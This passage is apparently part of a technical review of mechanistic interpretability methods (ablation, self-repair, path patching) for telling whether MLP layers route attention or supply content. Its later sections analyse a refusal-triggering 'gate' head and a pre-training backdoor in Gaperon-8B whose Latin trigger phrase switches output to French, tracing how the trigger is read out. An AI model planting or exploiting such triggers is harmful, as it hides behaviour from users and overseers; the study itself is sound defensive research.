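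Researchers nevertheless often draw strong conclusions from ablation. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about short conversations and zeroed each MLP layer in turn. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose, and linked the harmful layers to spurious signals and shortcuts. They then designed fine-tuning methods to suppress those layers and reported that these methods made the models more robust.

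But many of the models strongly favoured one answer. Phi-3-mini, for instance, was right on 97% of the questions whose answer was "no" and on 56% of those whose answer was "yes". If zeroing a layer happened to shift such a model towards "yes", its accuracy could rise whether or not the layer had encoded a shortcut.

### The MLP layers in the indirect-object study

*Interpretability in the Wild* is mostly about attention heads, and its main experiments leave every MLP layer intact. An appendix reports the effect of mean-ablating the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the logit for the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name. Ablating the first MLP layer made this difference negative. Ablating any one of the other eleven layers had little effect, but ablating all eleven together brought the difference to −1.1, about the same as ablating the first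 layer alone.

If the ablations had only deleted the information about which name was right, the logit difference should have been near zero. A negative value means something in the model still favoured the wrong name. The wrong name occurs twice in the sentence, so heads that copy names indiscriminately might well copy it more often.

The first result may mean that the first MLP layer extends the token embedding. Only one attention layer comes before it, so its input is still largely the embedding of the current token. The MLP layer adds a more detailed vector for that token, and all later components adapt to the sum during training. Ablating the layer is a bit like replacing each name with an average of names. This degrades the later queries, keys and values, and the model fails the task. On this reading, the layer is indispensable because nearly everything else uses the content it supplies,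 so its importance is not evidence of routing.

The researchers' test of the Name Movers, the heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence, gives some support for this. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that position. For all three Name Movers, the name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the stream already holds the name in a copyable form at that point. The paper doesn't report the same calculation on the stream before the MLP layer, which would show how much the layer contributes.

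The ablation's effect was not caused by the loss of GPT-2's attention sink at the first token, even though this layer creates the sink. Every template begins with a fixed word, and the researchers averaged the layer's outputs within templates. The average output at the first position was therefore the same as the normal output, which preserved the sink signal.

Another possibility is that the MLP layer does routing. Two of the heads that detect repeated names are in the first attention layer, just before this MLP layer. At the second "John", the MLP layer receives their output and could pass on a transformed version of it, which would eventually reach the Name Movers' queries and steer them away from "John". Mean ablation would remove this signal along with the details of the names. Ablating the layer only at the first mention of each name would separate the two accounts, because neither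 name has been repeated yet at those positions.

### The same layers at different positions

An MLP layer runs separately at every token, so researchers can ablate it at only some positions. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, did this in Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model with 48 layers that takes images and text. The task was to output the coordinates of the centre and bounding box of a marked liver lesion on CT scans. Lee zeroed MLP outputs in the model as it was before any fine-tuning and measured the loss on 80 correct answers, which was 0.653 in the intact model.

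| MLP layers zeroed | At which tokens | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 | Image | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| 19–21 | Text | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| 19–21 | All | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| 4–6 | Image | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| 28–30 | Image | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| 40–42 | Image | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

Layers 19 to 21 mattered about fifteen times as much at text tokens as at image tokens, even though image tokens made up most of each prompt. Ablating these layers at every token would give a rise of 0.696, but that total alone would not show that almost all of the rise came from the text tokens.

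These numbers also combine direct and indirect effects. The model predicts its answer at text positions, so zeroing an MLP layer there can change the output both directly and through later components. Zeroing a layer at image tokens can affect the answer only through later attention heads, which read keys and values from those positions. The rise of 0.621 for layers 4 to 6 is therefore entirely indirect, but the experiment doesn't show whether the heads attended to the wrong patches or copied worse information from the right ones.

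Lee had singled out layers 19 to 21 because, at image tokens, their MLPs greatly amplified the gradients that flow back to earlier layers during training. A gradient-based screen might rank these outputs highly, although removing them has little effect. Lee cautions that the ablation covers one task in one untuned model and doesn't show that these MLPs are unused in general. The experiment also used only zero ablation, so the large effects may include some spoofing.

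### Self-repair

A small effect can mislead too, because later components may make up for the missing one. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the right name, and two heads that normally lower that name's logit lowered it less.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated one layer at a time. In their example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers push down the leading answer in the intact model, but they push it down less when an attention layer that promotes it is ablated. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the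 middle of the network. An ablation there would make a layer look less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head that directly contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in every model family tested, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

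Part of the compensation for removing a head comes from normalisation. Removing the head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

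In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on when a component is lost and that self-repair has a single mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set those neurons to a series of values between their activations on a true statement and on its false partner, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Most of these units were chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity.

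If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay the same until the main signal is nearly gone, and then jump. For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line. Of those, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the verdict in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. In the two-names circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test behaved this way, and three did not. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is existing opposition that weakens under ablation, though it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer.

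The same work shows that zero ablation can strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 on either kind of statement produces a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one a false statement normally produces. Mean ablation would set the neuron to 2 here, but with real data Ahmad and colleagues found that the mean is neutral only on average and can be far from neutral for individual pairs of statements.

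One remedy for self-repair is to ablate a component together with any others that might replace it. In the GPT-2 study, the eleven later MLP layers looked unimportant when ablated individually but essential when ablated together. Lee's results show a milder version of this effect. Zeroing layer 19, 20 or 21 alone at image tokens changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002, while zeroing all three raised it by 0.044. However, ablating a group can only show that the group matters, not which of its members are responsible. A 32-layer model also has 4,960 possible groups of three layers, so researchers need some prior idea of which components can replace each other.

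Another remedy is to freeze the later components at their original outputs so that they can't compensate for the removal. But freezing everything downstream would leave only the layer's direct effect, so a router would score zero. A test for routing has to freeze the components that might compensate while letting the suspected head respond, as path patching does.

It is unclear how much self-repair hides routing in particular, because all these studies measure changes in the answer's logit or in a verdict. None measures whether later components restore a disturbed attention pattern. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired. They also point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair rarely hides the most important ones. It is more likely to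 hide borderline candidates.

### Activations the model never produces

An ablation may instead exaggerate a layer's importance by putting the model into a state that no real input could cause. The later layers were never trained on such states, so their failure may reveal little about what the missing output was for.

Zero ablation is the most exposed to this normalisation effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Zeroing the head reduced the norm of the final residual stream on all of these tokens, while mean ablation did so on 98.8% of them and resampling on 90.7%. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer came after this head, so only the normalisation could have caused the rise. They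 recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor.

Zeroing an MLP layer's output at the first token is especially risky, because if that layer creates the attention sink there, the ablation disturbs nearly every later head. Li and Janson do not ablate the first position in their zero ablations. That position holds the same padding token in every prompt, so its activations carry no information about the input.

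Resampling replaces the layer's output with one it produces on another prompt. The new output may conflict with the rest of the residual stream, which still carries information about the original prompt. In Li and Janson's comparison, resampling did almost as much damage as zeroing, which suggests that this kind of conflict is harmful. Counterfactual prompts reduce the conflict by keeping most of the words the same, but they exist only for tasks with a suitable structure.

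Optimal ablation reduces the damage most, but its definition does not require a* to resemble any output the layer produces. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, since any possible value might convey information to the later layers.

A graded experiment can help to interpret a large effect under zero ablation. The researcher varies the layer's output across the range of values it takes on real prompts, much as Ahmad and colleagues do with single neurons. If the behaviour weakens steadily within that range, the collapse at zero is unlikely to be purely an artefact. If the behaviour holds steady within the range and fails only outside it, the layer may supply a constant signal that the model needs, as in the example with s = 4 and s = 6, or the ablation may have broken the model. Patching in the layer's output from a natural prompt where the signal is absent can then help to distinguish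 these two explanations.

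## How can routing be told apart from supplying content?

To tell whether an MLP layer changes where a later attention head attends or what that head copies, researchers hold one part of the head fixed and let the rest respond to the layer's output. Ablation can't distinguish between these two effects.

### One head reading two positions

Suppose a head at the last position reads from two earlier positions, A and B. Full attention to A would add 1 to the logit difference, and full attention to B would subtract 1. Without the MLP layer's write, the attention scores are 2 for A and 0 for B. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

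The MLP layer then writes a vector at the last position that changes the head's query, and the scores become 0 for A and 2 for B. The weights swap, and the head adds −0.76. The vector itself favours neither answer, so its direct effect is zero, but its total effect is −1.52. If the researcher freezes the attention weights at 0.88 and 0.12 and leaves the vector in place, the head adds 0.76 again and the effect disappears.

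Another MLP layer could cause the same change by writing at A and B. Suppose its writes swap the two values and leave the keys unchanged. The weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12, but they now multiply −1 and 1, so the head again adds −0.76. Ablation would give the same result for both layers. Freezing the attention weights would not alter the second layer's effect, because that layer never changed them, but freezing the values would remove the whole effect.

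An MLP layer runs separately at every position, so a single layer could also do both. These are the head's contributions to the logit difference in each case:

| | Layer redirects the head | Layer swaps the values | Layer does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Write present, nothing frozen | −0.76 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Write present, attention weights frozen | 0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
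| Write present, values frozen | −0.76 | 0.76 | −0.76 |

A layer that both routes and supplies content has no total effect, so ablation would miss it. Its routing and content effects are each −1.52, and the term for simultaneous changes in weights and values adds 3.04, which cancels them. The sign of the routing effect depends on the starting point. Changing only the attention weights lowers the logit difference by 1.52 with the original values and raises it by 1.52 with the swapped values. When weights and values both change, there is no single answer to how much of the effect is routing, so a study should report the routing effect under both sets of values.

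### Running the test on a real model

Let m be the layer-10 MLP's output on a clean prompt, and m′ its output on a matched prompt. The researcher first measures the total effect by replacing m with m′, and records the attention weights and output of every later head with and without this patch. Heads whose attention weights change are candidates for routing, but many of those changes may not affect the answer.

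The next step is path patching: the researcher changes the layer's output only where one candidate head reads it. If x is the clean residual stream entering that head, the new query is

q′ = W_Q Norm(x − m + m′)

The head's keys and values, and the inputs of all other components that read the layer, still come from x. The researcher then runs the rest of the model with the head's new output and measures the change in F. Repeating this for the keys and then for the values gives three effects for the same head. An effect through the query or key is a routing effect, and an effect through the value is a content effect.

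This shows that a connection can carry an effect when everything else stays the same. To test whether the layer's total effect depends on that connection, the researcher patches the layer everywhere again and freezes the head's attention weights at their clean values. If the total effect is −2 and −0.5 remains after freezing, the change in attention accounted for three quarters of the effect. Freezing the head's whole output instead would remove its routing and content effects together, so the result would show that the head matters but not which of the two effects is responsible.

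Finally, the researcher unfreezes the attention weights. This should bring the effect back, but it mostly checks that the intervention works as intended. The researcher learns more by inserting the attention weights from the patched run into a clean run, where the MLP layer still writes m. If the behaviour changes as it did when the layer was changed, the new attention pattern is sufficient to produce the effect.

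The position of a write limits how it can affect an attention head at the last position. A write at the last position can't change the values at earlier positions, so it can affect the head mostly through the query. (It also changes the key and value at the last position, which matters if the head attends to its own position.) A write at an earlier position, like those at the image tokens in Lee's study, can affect the head only through keys and values.

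Freezing one head's attention at a time can miss routing that happens in an earlier head. If the MLP layer redirects a head in layer 12, a head in layer 20 may copy that head's new output with the same attention weights as before. Freezing only the layer 20 head's attention would then make the effect look like pure content. It is safer to freeze the attention of all heads after the MLP layer together before testing them one by one. If the effect survives with all of them frozen, the layer is not routing through attention, although it could still be switching neurons in later MLP layers.

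### Path patching

Path patching first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where the researchers changed what one attention head passed to the query, key or value input of later heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from a model's input to its output. Their smallest example is a network with two components and a residual stream:

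G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own copy makes it possible to change one path without the others:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If f₀ is an MLP layer and f₁ is a later head, then x₃ feeds the path from the MLP layer to the head, and x₁ feeds the MLP layer's direct path to the output. Changing the prompt for x₃ alone measures the effect through the head, and changing it for x₁ alone measures the direct effect. Because a real head has separate query, key and value inputs, x₃ splits into three copies, one for each input.

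Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually turn the experiment round. They name the paths that they think matter, feed every other path a different prompt and check whether the output stays the same. Their score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the other paths replaced) / (average change with all paths replaced)

A score of 100% means the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the model's output on the tested prompts, while a negative score means replacing the other paths did more damage than replacing everything.

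They applied this to induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a first-layer head records at the position of "athan" that the previous token was "N". An induction head in the second layer has a query for "N" that matches this record in the key, so it attends to "athan" and copies it through the value. The record therefore determines where the induction head reads, so this is a case of one attention head routing another.

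The test used a two-layer model without MLP layers and 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. Restricting only the query to the path in this account explained 48.7% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Restricting only the key explained 53.3%, only the value 64.1%, and all three at once 28.2%, so the simple account was badly incomplete. Some first-layer heads attend mainly to their own position, which gives the induction heads a second, transformed copy of the current token. Allowing those paths as well raised the query's figure to 72.6% and the value's to 86.2%. An MLP layer's signal could easily reach a head in a similar way, both directly and through components in between.

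Patching in two stages can test longer paths. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how Gemma-3-27B completes rhyming couplets. They ran a prompt whose first line ended in one word, such as "fright", but replaced the residual stream at that word with the stream from a prompt whose first line ended in another, such as "fear". During this run, they recorded the outputs of five chosen attention heads at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again, changing only those heads' outputs at the line break to the recorded ones. The second line rhymed with the other word in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire residual stream at the line break in the best layer. Patching MLP outputs at the line break had no effect. These results come from only five pairs of prompts.

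This is probably a content effect, although Ma and Rui call it routing because the heads move the rhyme from one position to another. Three of the five heads give about 95% or more of their attention to the last word of the line, so changing that word must mainly change what they copy. Path patching identified the connection, but separating content from routing would also require patching the attention weights alone.

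### What path patching assumes

Because of normalisation, replacing one component's write also rescales all the others, both in a head's input and in the final logits. Suppose other components have written 3 along the direction the query reads, and an MLP layer writes 4 at right angles to it. The stream then has length 5, so if Norm divides by the length, the query receives 3/5 = 0.6. Without the MLP write, it receives 3/3 = 1, which sharpens the head's attention even though the query matrix doesn't read that write.

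Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the normalisation before a head as part of that head, so they recompute it and count the rescaling as an effect of the path. Freezing the divisor at 5 would leave the query at 0.6 and show no effect. The rescaling changes where the head reads, but any large write at that position would do the same, so it is weak evidence that the layer has a specific routing role. Running the patch once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen shows how much of the effect depends on the rescaling.

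Researchers also can't assume that separate effects add up. In the induction experiment, the shares left unexplained by the query, key and value tests sum to 133.9%, compared with 71.8% when all three restrictions applied together. The score takes the absolute change in loss on each token, so opposite changes both count in separate tests but offset each other in a joint one. A bad query and a bad key may also ruin the same attention pattern, in which case the separate tests count the same damage twice. In the rhyme experiment, the joint effect was instead larger than the separate effects would suggest. When Ma and Rui directly replaced the outputs of the one, two or three heads that attended most to the last word, almost no completions changed their rhyme, but replacing five changed 46%.

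A high score for a set of paths doesn't mean that the set is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. With five such components, any three would fully explain the behaviour, and the test would not reveal the other two. Paths with opposite effects can also cancel on the tested prompts, so leaving them all out doesn't noticeably lower the score. They may not cancel on other kinds of prompts.

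Like activation patching, path patching misses any signal that is the same in both prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the next token is usually a larger number. The model put 88.1% of its probability on number tokens. They then replaced the input to one of two attention heads with the input from a prompt containing a different number, and the figure barely changed (88.0% for one head, 88.3% for the other). When they instead added noise to the number, it fell to 82.5% and 83.9%. They suggest that these heads detect that a number is present, regardless of which number it is.

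Researchers can use this limitation by changing one variable at a time. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small ten-layer transformers to find a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base. For the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the answer is 15. They replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the digit-position token with those from another prompt, leaving that token's own residual stream unchanged. When the other prompt had a different digit position, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases, but when only the number or the base differed, the answer never changed.

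A linear readout of the stream at that token could also recover the number divided by the base raised to the digit position (R² = 0.96), but the answer positions did not use this information through this connection. Similarly, finding a routing signal in an MLP layer's output would not show that any later head reads it. Because Darade and Thorat replaced keys and values together, their experiment doesn't show whether the digit position changed where the answer positions read or what they copied.

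### Cutting MLP layers out of factual recall

Researchers used freezing to study MLP layers before path patching was named. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", which lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. They then restored clean activations one place at a time, a method they call causal tracing.

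Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring MLP contributions at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention contributions.

To find out how the restored stream had its effect, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLP layers at that token frozen at their outputs from the noisy run. The restored stream could then affect the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLP layers. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. When they froze the attention layers at that token instead, they found no such contrast between lower and higher layers. This suggests that the early layers pass on the identity of the subject, and the middle MLP layers turn it into what the rest of the model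 needs for the answer.

This experiment shows that the MLP layers lie on the causal path, but not what later heads do with their output. The MLP layers could supply the fact as a value for later heads to copy, or they could change a key so that those heads attend to the subject. Meng and colleagues favour the first explanation, in which the MLP layers recall properties of the subject and attention in higher layers copies those properties to the last token.

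They supported it by editing the weights of a single middle MLP layer to store a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a test with 10,000 factual statements, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Redirecting attention could not by itself have copied "Paris" from a prompt that doesn't contain the word, so either the edited layer or some later component must have supplied it. The edit is better evidence than the tracing that the layer supplies content, but it shows what such a layer can be made to do, which may not be what it did originally. Patching only the keys, and then only the values, at the subject's last token would test the original mechanism more directly.

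### Patching attention patterns and head outputs

Measuring how much of an effect survives freezing can give ambiguous results when weights and values both change. A cleaner design uses two runs for which the routing and content hypotheses predict different answers. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used this design with looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same few layers several times.

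Their small models ran a block of two layers, each with four heads, six times. The input listed the arrows of a ten-node graph, a starting node and a number of steps, and the model had to name the node reached after that many steps. After training, the researchers froze the model, applied a trained linear map to the residual stream separately at each token, and ran the block once more. One map was trained to make the model advance one step beyond its previous answer, and another to make it advance two.

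Like MLP layers, these maps can't move information between tokens, so the frozen block has to find the next node. But the maps can change queries, keys and values, so the researchers had to test the attention patterns separately.

In one comparison, the graph in run 1 has an arrow from C to D, and the model's current node is C. In run 2 the current node is A, with arrows from A to B and from C to E. Left alone, run 1 gives D and run 2 gives B. Wu and colleagues then changed a selected head in run 2 in two ways. With α for attention weights and V for values, the head's output became

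pattern patch: α₁V₂

output patch: α₁V₁

With the pattern patch, the head should look up node C, as in run 1, but find run 2's arrow, giving the answer E. The output patch should carry over run 1's answer, D. The pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. When the researchers patched sixteen heads in the 2.6-billion-parameter looped model Ouro on a language task, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

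An answer of E is strong evidence of routing, because neither run gives E on its own. A patch that merely disrupted the model could stop it from answering B, but there would be no reason to expect E in particular. Run 1 also could not have supplied E as content, because its own arrow from C leads to D.

The researchers next tested how much of the trained map's effect depends on attention patterns. In the small models, accuracy on the next node was 39.2% without the map and 99.7% with it. Inserting the attention patterns from the run with the map into the run without it raised accuracy to 61.6%. Putting the patterns from the run without the map into the run with it lowered accuracy to 68.1%. Changing the patterns alone therefore produced 37% of the gain, while reverting them removed 52% of it. One likely reason for the difference is that the new patterns are more useful in combination with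 the map's changes to values and other parts of the stream. The patch also covered only the second layer's heads at the answer position, so it could not capture attention's full effect.

In Ouro, by contrast, the attention patterns of the selected heads accounted for nearly the whole effect. The model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with the map, and 248 with only the patterns inserted. When the patterns were replaced in the run with the map, it answered none correctly. It also answered none correctly when the experiment patched the values, used patterns from an unrelated graph or the wrong loop, or patched a different set of heads.

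The one-step and two-step maps allow a test in which both runs start from the same input and stream. Using the two-step run's attention patterns in the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The opposite patch raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three small models, which the researchers had chosen because their intermediate answers advanced by one step in some loops and by two in others. In the model they studied first, the shares reached only 45.4% and 60.9%.

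Wu and colleagues also ran a restoration test, in which they replaced the queries in one run with those from a run with a different starting node. They kept the original keys and values, so the heads attended to the wrong positions. Restoring the original output of the selected heads repaired 74.0% of the resulting errors in the small models and all 249 in Ouro, while restoring comparison heads repaired 0.5% in the small models and none in Ouro. The test identifies the heads through which the wrong queries caused errors, but it doesn't separate routing from content at those heads because it restores their whole output.

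### When the right attention pattern is not enough

A vector can redirect later heads and also affect the answer in other ways. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave models a short story followed by a question about it, such as the main character's name or the season. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position of another prompt, with a different story and question. When they did this at a middle layer, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. They call this request patching, and it worked across most of the 18 models and 15 retrieval tasks they tried.

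In a detailed study of Pythia-2.8b, the inserted vector came from prompts asking for the character's name, and the receiving prompts asked for the season. After request patching in layer 16, the model gave the name of the character in the receiving story an average probability of 0.69, and the season almost none. As in the graph experiment, the inserted vector came from a different story, so it could not have contained the answer. Heads that had attended to and copied the season stopped doing so, and other heads attended to and copied the name.

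This suggests that the request works by redirecting attention, so correcting the attention patterns should be enough to change the answer. Variengien and Winsor tested this with reference prompts that combined the receiving stories with the question about the name. They copied every head's attention to the story from these reference prompts into the prompts that still asked for the season. The model then gave the name a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 under request patching, and gave the season 0.06. Correcting the attention patterns was therefore enough to make the name more likely than the season, but not to make the model answer confidently.

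Most of the difference seems to lie in the late MLP layers. The researchers used path patching to measure each component's direct effect on the answer and compared it with the reference prompts. The changes below are shares of the total effect on those prompts:

| Intervention | Probability of the name | Change in attention heads' direct effect | Change in MLP layers' direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
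| Request patching | 0.69 | −11.4% | +4.8% |
| Attention patching | 0.14 | +9.2% | −26.0% |

With attention patching, the heads contributed at least as much as usual, while the MLP layers contributed considerably less. Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLP layers receive the name from the heads while the stream still contains a request for the season, and suppress the name because it doesn't fit. This would resemble McGrath and colleagues' finding that late MLP layers pushed down the leading answer. But these layers may equally well boost a name only when the stream contains a request for one, and stay inactive otherwise. The lower probability would then come from missing support rather than active suppression.

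Either way, the request affects late MLP layers as well as attention. Copying the attention patterns tests only whether they are sufficient to produce the new answer. To measure how much the new answer depends on them, a researcher could insert the new request while freezing the later heads' attention at its original pattern. If the name's probability then stayed near zero, the redirected attention would be necessary but not sufficient, and the late MLP layers would add support for the name after the heads had found it.

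## Which components have been found to route, and which only carry or read out a signal?

Few studies have traced a behaviour closely enough to assign each component a role. In those that have, a few attention heads usually select the information, and MLP layers more often convert a signal into output scores. The main exception is Gemma 3, where features in some MLP layers switch off features in later ones. None of these studies freezes attention weights to test whether an MLP layer routes, so most of the evidence about MLP layers comes from experiments with a different aim.

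### A head that starts a refusal

A model can represent a question as politically sensitive and still answer it. Models learn in training when to refuse, and *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) investigates which components turn such a representation into a refusal. In a companion study, Frank examined 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%, and Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%. Yet in all four models, a linear classifier recognised political sensitivity from mid-depth activations with 94–99% accuracy, even in political categories left out of its training data. If the models use the information that the classifiers detect, they differ mainly in how they act on it.

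The later study used 120 pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive prompt and a matched control. Frank generated a short continuation from the control prompt and measured how unlikely the model found it after each prompt. Let ℓ(s) and ℓ(c) be its average negative log-likelihood per token after the sensitive and the control prompt, and let G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). Swapping the output of head h between the two runs gives two scores:

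necessity = (ℓ(s) − ℓ(s; h ← c)) / G

sufficiency = (ℓ(c; h ← s) − ℓ(c)) / G

Here h ← c means that the head's output comes from the control run, and h ← s means that it comes from the sensitive run. The numerators and G are averages over all pairs.

In Qwen3-8B, head 17 of layer 17 ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution, so a screen based on that score would have missed it. It had the sixth-largest effect when Frank weakened a detection direction inside individual heads, and the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency among the ten heads in the swap test. Both scores are small, but none of 10,000 random sign flips of the data gave a product of the two as large. A stronger candidate could still exist among the 1,142 heads that Frank did not swap.

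Frank calls this head a gate and the later heads that strengthen the signal amplifiers. To test whether the later heads depend on the gate, Frank removed it and measured their direct contributions to refusal:

| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
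| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In a small check on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing one of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. But in each of the three models, one later head contributed more after removing the gate. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, so describing the gate as feeding amplifiers is too simple there. Nine other models were only screened, which suggested candidate heads but did not test whether later heads depend on them. All these measures are also internal and may not predict the text a model generates.

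It is unclear whether the gate head routes in the strict sense, by changing which tokens later heads attend to. Frank measured what the later heads contribute, but did not report whether their attention changes when the gate is missing. Those heads attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. If they attend to the same tokens without the gate, they are probably copying a weaker signal from those tokens, which would mean the gate supplies content rather than routing.

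MLP layers contribute substantially to this circuit, but their role is undefined. They supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 varied pairs and about 61% on prompts that shared a single topic. Frank also swapped whole MLP layers in Qwen3-8B, using a different score that measures how far the components' writes at the last position point along the direction separating sensitive from control prompts. The leading MLP layers had necessity scores of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate head. However, an MLP layer is a much bigger unit than a single head, and the score counts anything a layer writes directly along that direction. The result supports calling these layers carriers of the signal, but Frank didn't split them into features, so some of them may also route.

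The natural place to look for an MLP router in this circuit is just before the gate head in layer 17, in layers 15 and 16, where the signal that marks a prompt as sensitive forms. The gate head attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts, but to punctuation on controls with the same syntax. The word's embedding could cause this difference, or an MLP layer's output could change the head's keys or query. Path patching the MLP outputs of layers 15 and 16 into only the head's key and query inputs would distinguish these explanations.

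### A readout in the last MLP layer

The evidence for readout is clearer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The model's developers planted this trigger during pre-training, and the paper warns that a trigger introduced by fine-tuning could work differently.

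The researchers replaced the embeddings of the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, then used activation patching to restore one component at a time. They measured the effect as the average score of French words minus that of English words. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 first gather the trigger at the last position. No single head there recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. The MLP in the final layer recovered 62%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. Attention in layer 17 made the next-largest contribution, 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what the layer's attention does.

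Linear classifiers trained to distinguish French from English text gave the stream at the last position a near-zero probability of being French through most of the middle and late layers, then a probability of almost 1 at the final layer. The researchers suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction. That is hard to confirm because the direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, but the classifier results do show that the last MLP layer receives something unlike ordinary French and converts it into French scores.

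The middle MLP layers (5 to 30) seem to do little. Restoring any one of them moved the output 5–20% further away from French, which the researchers treat as an artefact of putting a clean output into an otherwise noisy run. None of these layers can restore the behaviour alone, but the model may still depend on them, since the researchers did not remove individual MLP layers from a run with an intact trigger.

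They also patched MLP outputs only at the last position, which leaves the early part of the circuit partly untested. The heads in layers 3 and 4 attend mainly to the later trigger tokens when the tokens are in the right order, but their attention spreads out when the order is scrambled. Because these heads use keys from all nine trigger positions, an MLP layer could help steer them by writing at one of the first eight, and this experiment would not detect it.

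The early results also depend on how the researchers damage the trigger. When they replaced its tokens with common English words instead of noise, the final MLP layer's share changed by no more than about 3 points. But restoring the whole stream at the last position in layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with noise. The noise had apparently damaged the other trigger positions so badly that the next few layers could not use them. The readout is therefore well established, but the role of MLP layers in assembling the trigger remains mostly untested.

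### MLP features that hold back an answer

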